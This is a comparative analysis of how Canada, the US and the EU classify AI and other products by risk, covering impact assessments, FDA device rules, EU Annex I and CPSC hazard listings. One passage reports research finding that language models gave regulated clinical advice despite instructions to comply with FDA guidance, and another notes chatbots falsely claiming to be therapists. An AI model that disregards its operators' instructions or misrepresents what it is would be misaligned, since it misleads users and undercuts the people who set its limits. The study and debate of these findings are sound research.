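The difference in level could matter to claimants. The department put the tool's accuracy at 90 per cent for claims with no change. In the first assessment, it estimated that people whose higher benefit the tool missed would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It left those amounts out of the second assessment. Staff make random checks and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks. But at Level I the department has no duty to tell people that software is sorting their claims, so few would know to ask for a recalculation.

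### The published assessments and the AI register

Departments publish their assessments on the government's open data website, including assessments of systems for refugee sponsorship, study permits and facial recognition for passports. There seems to be no official total or breakdown by level. The interview software and the later insurance tool are in Level I. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports "little to no impact" for an automated passport tool, which suggests that it is also in Level I. The earlier insurance tool is in Level II, along with an assistant for pay officers and a system that sorts visitor visa applications. None of these six systems reached Level III, but six are too few to show how the levels are distributed.

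The Canadian government published the first public register of its AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. About 39 per cent of the systems, or roughly 160, were in production, and 44 per cent were still in development. Only 21.4 per cent used personal information, though the entries for another 24.4 per cent did not describe their data.

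There are far fewer published assessments than registered systems, but the gap doesn't measure how many departments broke the rules. Systems in development do not need a final assessment yet, and the directive doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, whose fraud detection system is on the register. Das and colleagues also found that 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, but that alone doesn't put them out of scope, because officers who decide on applications are internal users too. One registered tool highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' applications to hire foreign workers, which seems to be the kind of support the scope guide covers.

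A list showing whether each system is in scope, and its level if it has one, would settle the matter, but the fields that Das and colleagues describe include neither. The Canadian government promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

There also seems to be no public audit comparing departments' answers with how their systems work. Academic reviews have mostly examined the forms. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises an early assessment for subjective yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, with no room to elaborate. The Secretariat has since added some open questions, but Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Is This Not Enough?* that only 9 of the 65 risk questions in the visa assessment ask for a long answer.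 The immigration department reported having documents on testing for bias and data quality, but the public can't see many of them.

The visa system approves some applicants' eligibility automatically and leaves every refusal to an officer, who does not see the sorting rules. On that basis the department rated the effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compared this with Reddit posts by applicants, who described long waits that disrupted jobs and family visits and guessed at how much money they needed to show. The posts can't show that the software caused any delay or refusal, and only about 5 per cent of those collected were specifically about visitor visas. But they suggest that the form leaves out a harm, since an applicant can lose a job offer while waiting for an answer.

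The visa system's Level II score led to a useful outside review, which a Level I system would not need. Reviewers at the National Research Council, a federal research body, praised the simple model and suggested testing more complex ones. The department kept the simple model because it is easier to explain.

### Copilot and other general tools

The directive covers generative AI whenever it supports an administrative decision, but separate government guidance covers the general-purpose tools themselves. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* lists a notice on configuring Microsoft Copilot, another that makes GCtranslate the default translation tool, and directions for managing AI agents. In its guide to generative AI, the Government of Canada (2024) tells institutions to evaluate such tools for their potential to help employees, not replace them.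 The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to consult both that guide and the directive before adopting AI.

Copilot therefore has no score of its own. A department has to assess it when staff start using it for a purpose such as eligibility decisions, and using an existing system to deliver a different service counts as a significant change that requires a new assessment. In principle, this deals well with the assistant that a firm buys to write letters and later uses to review CVs.

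Someone has to notice the change, as with the US nurse who pastes a patient's notes into a general chatbot. The questionnaire is designed for projects with a description, a responsible senior official and a launch date, and a use like hers has none of these. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a government chatbot, and many of the internal AI tools on the register are cleared for moderately sensitive information. That clearance protects the data but also makes it easier for staff to use the tools on client files.

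### Is the scoring worth the trouble?

The best argument for Canada's method is that it covers uses nobody thought to list. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which handles pay for much of the federal workforce, built a prototype assistant to help its officers clear a backlog of pay problems. A list of dangerous AI uses would probably omit pay administration, but mistakes there can leave people without money they have earned. The department scored the assistant in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* even though officers make every decision. The assistant received 54 raw points, or 46 after the deduction, and was in Level II either way. A federal system for scoring permit applications would also need an assessment in Canada, but the EU's list may not include it.

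This coverage takes a lot of work. A department answers up to 106 questions at the design stage and again before launch, and it should revisit its answers regularly and whenever the system's function changes. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, the data and the technology, and advice from lawyers and privacy officials. This is manageable for a few dozen systems that affect many people, but would be hard to justify for every small use of a chatbot.

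The bigger weakness is that the department scores itself and has reasons to prefer a low score, since Level II requires an expert review and Level III requires top-level approval. The website also shows the score in real time, which *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) did not find in the other templates it compared. On the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page, officials invite departments to use the tool "as many times as you need". Seeing the score change helps honest teams plan, but it also lets a team see which answer would move its system down a level.

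The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions it gives an unknown danger the lowest available score, so a team that has never checked whether its system disadvantages some clients can get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

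The government's replies are partly convincing. The second assessment is meant to check the first against the finished system, departments must be ready to supply evidence on request, and the Secretariat oversees compliance. The Secretariat also has a guide meant to make answers more consistent, according to GCwiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Secretariat staff call the questionnaire a work in progress and have expanded it from 51 risk questions to 65. The added questions make the form more thorough but do little to correct wrong answers that nobody checks.

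Publication is a stronger safeguard. The Secretariat published every answer behind the hiring tool's score, so anyone can find the doubtful points, whereas a US agency's determination may appear as a single label in a spreadsheet. The Secretariat could make better use of this openness at little cost by scoring unknown risks at the highest option and requiring an expert review for any system that reaches Level I only because of the mitigation deduction.

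## Medical devices in US and EU law

A company that invents a new kind of medical device needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, mostly follow *general controls*, which are basic rules on things like manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also have *special controls*, which the FDA writes for each type of device and which may include particular tests. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need *premarket approval*, which requires extensive evidence, usually including clinical trials.

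### Class III by default

A new kind of device automatically falls into Class III, even if it looks harmless. A device counts as new if it has no *predicate*, a similar device already legally on the market. If it has one, the maker can file a *510(k)*, a notification arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to the predicate. A device found equivalent goes into the predicate's class.

In Ullmann-Margalit's formula, the trigger is the lack of a predicate, and the presumption is that only the strictest controls can make the device safe enough. The presumption therefore covers devices that nobody foresaw, unlike a list such as Annex III. The default is also harsher than the EU's or the US government's defaults for AI, because a maker that does nothing can't sell the device.

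Makers can rebut the presumption with a *De Novo* request. Congress created this route in 1997, about two decades after it set up the classes. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, it works as follows:

1. The maker concludes that there is no predicate, or files a 510(k) and learns this from the FDA. Until 2012, only the second option existed.
2. The maker proposes Class I or II. It explains why the controls of that class are enough, and supplies test results, clinical data where relevant, and a comparison of benefits and risks.
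3. The FDA has 15 days to check that the request is complete. It then looks for an existing device type that the product fits.
4. If the evidence has gaps, the FDA can stop the clock and ask for more. The maker has 180 days to answer everything, with no extensions.
5. The FDA grants the request if the controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. If it declines, the device stays in Class III, and the maker must apply for premarket approval or come back with better evidence.

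The FDA aims to decide De Novo requests within 150 review days. *FDA De Novo Classification Database Grants Analysis 2026*, a guide from the trade website MedDeviceGuide, says the agency has committed to meeting this goal for at least 70 per cent of requests. Because the clock stops in step 4, a request could take 330 calendar days and still meet the goal. In a recent comparison, the guide counts 47 De Novo grants and 33 original premarket approvals. It reports 3 grants in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 5 a year earlier, but these numbers are too small to show much.

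A De Novo grant also applies to later devices of the same type. The FDA publishes a new classification regulation, along with any special controls and usually a summary of the evidence, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate. In 2018, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. A competing product, EyeArt, later went through the lighter 510(k) route.

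The FDA therefore makes a case-by-case decision once and turns it into a rule, which is close to what Kaplow recommends for questions that come up often. A successful claim under the EU's Article 6(3) exemption has no such effect on later products. Under the US method, however, the first company pays for evidence that its competitors can build on. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many firms with generative AI products are waiting for clearer rules and that no one really wants to go first.

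### What makes software a medical device

The presumption of Class III applies only once a product counts as a device, and US law has no presumption about that. The law defines a device largely by whether someone intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the FDA judges the maker's intention on the facts.

*Meaning of intended uses*, a US federal regulation reproduced in the eCFR, defines a product's intended use by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Claims, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it can all show this intent. Those circumstances include its knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that the company neither labels nor advertises it for. Under the EU definition, by contrast, intended purpose depends on what the provider publishes.

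If a device is authorised or exempt from authorisation, the FDA won't treat its maker as intending a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way. The rule covers only these devices and only their use by health professionals, so on its wording it would not help a chatbot company whose customers ask about their own symptoms.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers questions using health records that people upload. Its website states, "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), written by two students and published by the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that this disclaimer isn't enough because OpenAI knows people ask its chatbots about their health, and because leaving out safeguards against self-diagnosis is a design choice that is evidence of intent.

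The argument about missing safeguards would apply equally to a medical encyclopaedia, which doesn't stop readers from diagnosing themselves either. The paper's stronger argument is that ChatGPT Health, unlike a reference website, fits its answers to a person's own records. If someone uploads a blood test and asks what is wrong, and the software names a disease, it is hard to see what that function is for other than diagnosis. OpenAI could reply that the product helps people understand results and prepare for appointments, and that the doctor still makes the diagnosis. The FDA has not settled the question.

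### General-purpose articles

US device law also has an exemption for products with many uses. Under 21 CFR 807.65(c), in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, manufacturers of "general purpose articles such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment" don't have to register with the FDA. The uses of these articles must be "generally known by persons trained in their use", and nobody may label or promote them for medical purposes. A company that sells glass beakers to schools, paint factories and hospitals would typically qualify. Exempt manufacturers also don't have to file a 510(k) premarket notification, because that duty falls on companies that have to register.

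This is probably the closest device law comes to a rule for general-purpose models, but a chatbot only partly fits it. A model that drafts letters and writes code is plainly general-purpose, and its maker can avoid advertising it for medical use. The condition about trained users is harder to meet. A chemist knows what a reagent can and can't do, but a chatbot's users are mostly members of the public, and even its developer could not list all its uses. The law exempts the maker on the assumption that the user understands the product.

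The exemption releases a manufacturer from registration but doesn't establish that the article isn't a device, and it ends when the company promotes the article for medical use. A company with a general chatbot and a health version of it might therefore qualify for the exemption for the general chatbot but not for the health version, even if both run on the same model.

Another paragraph exempts some makers of components for other companies' devices. A developer that sells a device company access to its model looks much like a component supplier. If it is treated as one, the device company is responsible to the FDA for a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

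### A chatbot for doctors and a chatbot for patients

Congress has removed some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January, the FDA explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces or continuous glucose readings.
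2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, and asks which antibiotic to prescribe, an example close to one the FDA gives. Software that names only one antibiotic fails the third condition, but since January the FDA has said it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the doctor then uploads a photograph of the patient's rash, the chatbot's analysis of that image is a device function. Recommending an antibiotic is also a device function if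 the company intends it for emergencies, because the FDA thinks a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning.

The FDA classifies each function of a product separately, so a single program can contain both regulated and unregulated functions. That works for software with separate buttons for guidelines and scans. A chatbot has a single text box, so a doctor could switch between unregulated and regulated uses several times in an afternoon without noticing.

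It's also doubtful that a language model can meet the fourth condition. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that it can't, because the model's stated reasons are themselves output that may not reflect how it reached the answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. This seems right about explanations, but the FDA does not require a doctor to see inside the software. The agency suggests providing a plain-language summary of the method, the data and the validation studies, plus the relevant facts about the patient. A chatbot that quotes the guideline it relies on, with a working link, might meet that standard, but only if its maker had validated it for the purpose.

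The fourth condition resembles OPM's test for hiring software, but OPM asks whether officials actually review the record, while the FDA asks whether the maker intends the software to make review possible. The software therefore doesn't become a device when a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading the reasons.

The two US schemes can therefore classify the same tool differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs classes its summaries of clinical data as high-impact, while the FDA lists patient data summaries among the functions that can fall outside device law.

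The FDA's formal position is much stricter on software for patients. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, and the four conditions don't exempt it. In practice, the FDA leaves many low-risk functions alone. Its *general wellness* policy, also revised in January, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency now says that it won't focus its oversight on some wellness products that measure things like blood glucose. A chatbot that suggests going to bed earlier is probably a wellness product, but one that tells a user that their tiredness is anaemia is giving a diagnosis, and a single follow-up question can lead from the first to the second.

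### When models are told to stay within the rules

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions can stop a language model from giving the kind of advice that the FDA regulates as a device function. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), they evaluated two popular models on a range of clinical scenarios, using the FDA's criteria for decision support. Both models readily gave such advice. According to the researchers' preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), the models did so even though the researchers had told them to comply with the FDA's guidelines. This was most common in simulated emergencies, according to *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Weissman is a fellow.

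The result is a problem for a company that relies on a written exclusion. An instruction to the model acts on every answer, so it is a stronger measure than a line in the terms of use, and it still failed. But the study does not show that the chatbots were illegal devices, because device status depends on the maker's intent, and the output is at most evidence of that intent. The preprint described the advice as a violation of the FDA's requirements, while the abstract of the published article calls it only "device-like".

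The FDA has also relaxed the standard since the experiment, which used guidance from 2022. Some of the single recommendations that failed under that guidance might be acceptable now. The finding about emergencies holds, because the FDA still treats advice for urgent decisions as a device function.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, and the results are hard to predict. Today's models follow instructions better than those of 2024, but they also have more medical knowledge, and a model with high confidence in the right answer may be more likely to give it. Someone who collapses in front of a bystander is probably better off if the chatbot breaks the rule, provided that its advice is correct. The researchers conclude only that models need regulation if hospitals formally adopt them for clinical use.

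### Has the FDA authorised a device built on a language model?

UpDoc, which makes software for people with type 2 diabetes, says it has the first cleared device with a language model that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But in September a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none with generative AI.

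The FDA's record may explain the difference. A doctor sets the insulin plan in UpDoc, and the patient reports blood glucose, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking. The software then calculates the dose from the doctor's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "conversation service" but never mentions a language model. The agency also requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic through later updates, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The department's statement and UpDoc's claim could both be accurate if the FDA counts only the function that calculates the dose. Neither the department nor UpDoc has explained the discrepancy.

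UpDoc did not need a De Novo request because it used an older insulin-dosing product, d-Nav, as its predicate. The FDA cleared UpDoc in 85 days, without clinical studies, after reviewing software tests and trials of whether patients and doctors could operate it safely. Both products are classified under a regulation for lung-function calculators. Using predicates saves a lot of work, but it can extend an old category far beyond its original scope.

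Keeping the language model out of the calculation is a sensible design that other companies will probably copy, but it doesn't remove every risk from the model. If the model records a spoken glucose reading of 118 as 180, the calculator will apply the doctor's plan correctly but to the wrong number.

The FDA also approved a plan listing changes that UpDoc may make without a new application, such as adding languages or new ways to enter data. Such a plan is useful for software that changes after sale, but the company must be able to describe the changes in advance, which it cannot do for a general chatbot's new uses.

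### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports calls for a clearer line between devices and wellness products, and for distinguishing products people buy directly from those a clinician prescribes and oversees. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for their mental health.

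A chatbot's false claim to be a therapist is good evidence of intended use if the company wrote it. If the chatbot made up the claim in conversation, it is less clear whose intention the claim shows. The rule refers to statements by the people responsible for the product and their representatives, and its drafters were surely not thinking of products that make statements themselves.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, and it received hundreds of comments. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's main idea as a risk framework with two axes. The first is what the AI does, which ranges from giving information to directing someone's action, acting under supervision, and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. This is a case-by-case assessment, though much simpler than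 Canada's 65 risk questions. It would apply to the finished product and its intended use, so the same model could face light checks in one device and heavy ones in another.

The FDA also asks how to evaluate a device that has too many possible inputs to test them all. It suggests an approach based on how doctors qualify, with exams first, then supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. For devices built on another company's model, it suggests a *master file*, through which the model's developer could give the FDA confidential information without sharing it with the device company. Filing would be voluntary and, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), would not authorise the model for any device use.

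None of this is policy yet, and the FDA has said it hasn't considered whether the ideas fit its legal powers. General chatbots would remain outside the scheme unless the agency decided that their makers intend a medical use.

### Annex I of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act deals with medical devices through Article 6(1), which classifies AI systems as high-risk separately from Annex III. A system is high-risk under this article if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a *safety component* of one, and if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment (an outside check before sale). These laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, cars, medical devices and other products.

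Annex I lists laws, so the AI Act adopts risk decisions that other legislators have already made. The European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that Article 6(1) doesn't bring any new product under those laws. Providers also can't avoid high-risk classification by choosing an easier assessment procedure. Makers of some toys and machines can skip third-party assessment if they follow official standards, but their AI systems are still high-risk.

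A component can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm, or because its failure would endanger people or property. In the Commission's example, software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating isn't, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold. The provider controls the result of the first test by declaring the component's purpose, but has much less control over the second, which depends on how the product can fail.

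The Article 6(3) exemption covers only Annex III, so it does not apply here. A provider that disagrees with the classification has to contest the product's status under the sectoral law.

### Rule 11

For medical software, that argument is mostly about Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The regulation sorts devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Most makers of Class I devices can certify their own products. From Class IIa upwards, the maker needs a *notified body*, a private organisation that a government has approved to inspect products.

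Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if the decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is Class IIa, or Class IIb if changes in vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is Class I.

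Nearly any software that helps diagnose or treat people must be assessed by a notified body, so it is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act if it uses AI. Only a small group of medical AI systems falls outside this category, such as apps that estimate fertile days for couples trying to conceive.

The two systems treat the antibiotic chatbot very differently. In the United States, it can be outside device law altogether if the doctor can check its reasons. In the EU, a product with the same declared purpose is at least Class IIa, and probably higher if a wrong antibiotic could be fatal, because Rule 11 does not lower the class when a doctor reviews the output. UpDoc's insulin software would also be high-risk in the EU if the system as a whole counts as AI, even though its dose calculator involves no generative AI.

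The EU is more lenient than the US about products with no declared medical purpose. The preamble to the EU's device regulation states that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. Unlike the corresponding US exemption for general-purpose articles, this exclusion has no condition about trained users. Knowledge of how people actually use a product also counts for less in the EU, because the maker's claims largely decide the product's purpose.

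The presumption in paragraph 12 of the Commission's guidelines probably doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. A company that advertises a chatbot for "any task" may be treated as having accepted hiring as an intended purpose under Annex III. To be high-risk for a medical use, however, the chatbot must first be a device under the device regulation, which has its own definition of intended purpose. An advertisement that mentions neither use could therefore make a chatbot high-risk for ranking nurses but not for diagnosing patients, which is an odd result.

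*New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (2024) says that chatbots claiming to give medical advice are on the EU market in a way that is "likely illegal", because their makers have not gone through the medical device process. A company that does go through it faces a further difficulty if its product uses a general-purpose model. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out that EU device law expects the maker to define and estimate a product's risks for a specific medical task, but the underlying model keeps abilities unrelated to that task.

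### What changed in 2026

The amendments of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties for Annex I products to 2 August 2028, eight months after those for Annex III. Their new definition of a safety component matters for AI inside a larger device, such as software that adjusts the flow of an infusion pump. It makes little difference to stand-alone diagnostic software, which is itself the product and so doesn't have to be a safety component. The Commission's examples date from May, before the amendments, so some may not appear in the final guidelines.

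A separate proposal may bring a bigger change. In December 2025, as part of a wider revision of device law, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. For those in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements have to be introduced through each sector's own rules. Diagnostic software would still be classified as high-risk, and notified bodies would still check it, but the Act's detailed duties on matters such as training data and human oversight would no longer bind its makers directly.

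## Consumer products: listed hazards and individual findings

The FDA examines new kinds of medical devices before they are sold, but most consumer products in the United States go on sale without such a check. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with dangerous products afterwards. Under section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, it can order a company to stop selling a *substantial product hazard*, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the units already sold. The CPSC can examine a product and decide that it is such a hazard, or it can list features that always make a product one.

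### Two routes in one statute

On the individual route, the CPSC must find a defect and a substantial risk of injury to the public. Under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2064* of the U.S. Code, the risk can be substantial because of the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products, the severity of the risk or some other reason. Under 16 CFR 1115.12, as reproduced by LegalFix, any one of these factors can be enough, and even a single defective product can present a substantial risk.

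Useful products can be dangerous without being defective. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives the example of a knife, which has to be sharp to work. A kite made of electrically conductive material is defective, because the material makes it prettier but could electrocute someone if the kite touches a power line. Labelling and marketing can also make a product defective. For example, shoes sold for long-distance running are defective if running long distances in them could injure people's tendons.

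CPSC staff bring the case and have to prove it, so there is no presumption against the product. The company can demand a hearing before the agency orders a recall.

In 2008 Congress added section 15(j), which lets the CPSC list product features as substantial product hazards. The CPSC may list a feature only if people can readily observe it, a voluntary industry standard already addresses it, that standard has reduced injuries, and most products already comply with the standard. The list had six entries in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards*. They cover certain hair dryers, children's outerwear with drawstrings, seasonal lights, extension cords and two kinds of window covering.

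A listed feature "shall be deemed" a substantial product hazard, so this is a closed list. A company can ask a court to review a new entry within 60 days, or argue that its product lacks the feature. Proving that its jackets have never hurt anyone does not help. The company can still have a hearing before a recall order, but the staff no longer have to prove the defect.

Both routes depend on companies reporting problems. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC immediately if it has information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create such a hazard. Employers have no similar duty to tell a regulator that their staff have started using a chatbot to rank job applicants.

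### Drawstrings on children's clothes

A drawstring on a child's hood can catch in a playground slide and strangle the child. A waist drawstring can catch in the door of a bus that then drives off. In July 1994, at the CPSC's urging, a number of manufacturers and retailers agreed to remove or change the drawstrings on children's hoods. In 1997, the standards body ASTM approved a voluntary standard that ruled out hood and neck drawstrings in sizes for children of roughly 18 months to 10 years and limited the length of waist drawstrings in sizes up to about age 14.

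In 2006 the CPSC's compliance office warned companies that it considered hood and neck drawstrings defective. Over the next five years it took part in 115 recalls covering about 2.5 million garments. In May 2010 the agency proposed listing the drawstrings as a substantial product hazard. It received seven comments and issued the final rule, *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), in July 2011. The rule took effect that August, 15 months after the proposal but 17 years after the first agreement with the industry.

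By then the voluntary standard had prevented most deaths from hood and neck drawstrings. Reported deaths had fallen from one a year in 1985–1996 to one every four years in 1999–2006, a drop of 75 per cent. With three more deaths in 2007–2010, the drop over the whole period from 1999 to 2010 was at most 58 per cent.

The CPSC also had to show that most garments complied, but it had no sales figures. It assumed that each of about 55 million children got one new outer garment a year, or 275 million garments in five years. The recalled garments were about 1 per cent of that total, so the CPSC put compliance at about 99 per cent. This assumes the recalls caught every noncompliant garment, which is unlikely, but compliance could have been several points lower and still have been high.

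The listing still required some judgement. Clothing companies asked the CPSC to exempt adult clothes, since an adult's extra-small sweatshirt can look like a child's. The agency exempted garments that companies clearly market only to adults, but not ambiguous ones that a child could foreseeably wear. It noted that one shop might hang the same sweatshirt in the women's section and another in the children's.

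### The Zen Magnets case

Zen Magnets, a company in Denver, sold sets of small, strong magnetic balls that people build into shapes. If a child swallows two or more, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine and make holes in it. The CPSC estimates that hospital emergency departments treated at least 4,500 cases involving magnets of this kind between 2009 and 2018, and it knows of two deaths, according to CPSC's *Ingestion of High-Powered Magnetic Balls and Magnetic Cubes Poses Serious Risk* (2021). The case against Zen went through these steps:

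1. In August 2012, as Justia's *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* recounts, the staff filed a complaint against Zen and two other sellers. The other two settled in 2014.
2. An administrative law judge, who hears an agency's cases before its leaders do, took evidence in December 2014.
3. In March 2016 the judge ruled mostly for Zen. He ordered refunds only for magnets sold without adequate warnings or age recommendations.
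4. In October 2017 the commissioners who lead the CPSC overturned that ruling by three votes to one and ordered Zen to stop selling the magnets. It was the first staff appeal that they had heard in two decades, according to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Hears Rare Oral Argument in Zen Magnets Recall Litigation* (2017).
5. In 2018 a federal district court accepted the commissioners' reasoning but threw out their order, because it thought that one of them had shown bias.
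6. In August 2020 a federal appeals court rejected the finding of bias, in the Tenth Circuit's *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020).
7. In August 2021, nine years after the complaint, the CPSC announced a mandatory recall of about 10 million magnets, with refunds.

Much of the argument was about misuse. The judge accepted that swallowed magnets can kill, but reasoned that nobody who uses the product properly is in danger. In CPSC's *Final Decision and Order* (2017), the commissioners replied that a product can be defective solely because of misuse that its maker could reasonably foresee. They cited an earlier case in which a court let the agency act on the danger to people who remove the protective shields from their lawnmowers.

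Zen argued that careful owners keep track of their magnets. Its expert witness owned more than 18,000 and said he had lost four. The staff's expert had analysed 95 reports of children swallowing magnets, which in many cases other people had lost, shared or left within reach. Zen had also supplied customers with 220,881 spare magnets. The commissioners also dismissed Zen's argument that it marketed its magnets differently from its rivals, because marketing doesn't change how magnets injure the intestine.

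Buerkle (2017), in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Buerkle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, disagreed about misuse. She read the regulation as not recognising a design defect that comes only from misuse, and she thought the staff had not proved that Zen's later warnings were inadequate. Her reading would protect makers of ordinary products from blame for how people misuse them, but it would also leave the agency little basis for acting on a hazard that arises almost entirely from the normal behaviour of small children.

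### Why one took 15 months and the other nine years

These cases do not establish that lists are quick and individual findings are slow, because the CPSC used both methods on each product, although its general rule on magnets was a safety standard and not a listing under section 15(j). It proposed the standard in 2012 and approved it in 2014. The appeals court struck it down in 2016 because the agency's findings were incomplete and poorly explained, according to Morrison Foerster's *Tenth Circuit Hears Challenge to Lower Court's Ruling on High-Powered Magnets*. The agency issued a similar rule in 2022, which the same court upheld in 2025, according to Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025).

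| | Drawstrings | Small, strong magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Product by product | 115 recalls in five years | Complaint in 2012, recall in 2021 |
| General rule | Proposed in 2010, in force in 2011 | Proposed in 2012, struck down in 2016, replaced in 2022, upheld in 2025 |

Both methods were fairly quick for drawstrings and slow for magnets, so the product probably explains more of the difference in speed than the method does. A clothing company can leave out a drawstring at little or no cost and still sell the jacket. A magnet seller can't weaken its magnets without removing the reason to buy them, so Zen was defending its main product. The commissioners therefore had to weigh the magnets' risk against their usefulness, which they would not have had to do for a drawstring.

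The clothing industry had also largely accepted the rule before the CPSC wrote it. Section 15(j) lets the agency list only hazards on which most companies already agree, so its listings were always likely to go smoothly. The magnet case included two years of litigation about bias because the commissioners had spoken about the magnets while making the general rule. Zen was also unusual in refusing to settle, since most recalls are voluntary.

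EU lawmakers wrote Annex III without this kind of agreement. No standard for hiring software had a record of preventing harm, and European standards bodies were still writing most of the AI Act's standards in October 2026. Lawmakers can have good reasons to act earlier than section 15(j) would allow, since waiting for a proven standard means accepting the harm in the meantime. But they will probably face more disputes about their list than the CPSC did about drawstrings.

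### When a pen becomes a children's product

The commissioners in the Zen case did not decide whether the magnets were toys, because they had already found a defect. The judge had decided that a toy safety standard, which limits the strength of loose magnets, covered sets Zen had sold without warnings or for children under 14. He thought the same magnets were not toys if they came with warnings and suitable age recommendations.

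US law draws a similar line for all consumer products. A *children's product* is one that its maker designs or intends primarily for children aged 12 or younger. An outside laboratory must test it, and it needs a certificate showing that it complies with the safety rules. A *general-use product* is everything else. Some general-use products also need testing and a certificate, but the children's rules don't apply to them. Under 16 CFR 1200, CPSC's *Children's Products* explains, the agency considers four factors:

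- what the manufacturer states about the intended use, including on a label, if the statement is reasonable
- whether the packaging, display or advertising presents the product as suitable for children aged 12 or younger
- whether consumers commonly recognise it as a product for such children
- the agency staff's guidelines on which products suit which ages

The CPSC decides case by case whether something is a children's product. The law sets no presumption either way, although the agency advises companies that are unsure to follow the children's rules. A plain ballpoint pen is for general use, even though children write with it, and so is one with the name of a primary school on it. The same pen may become a children's product if the maker adds childish decorations or something to play with, but a pen with a silly head on top may amuse adults just as much. An expensive gold pen with a cartoon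 emblem may still be mainly for adults.

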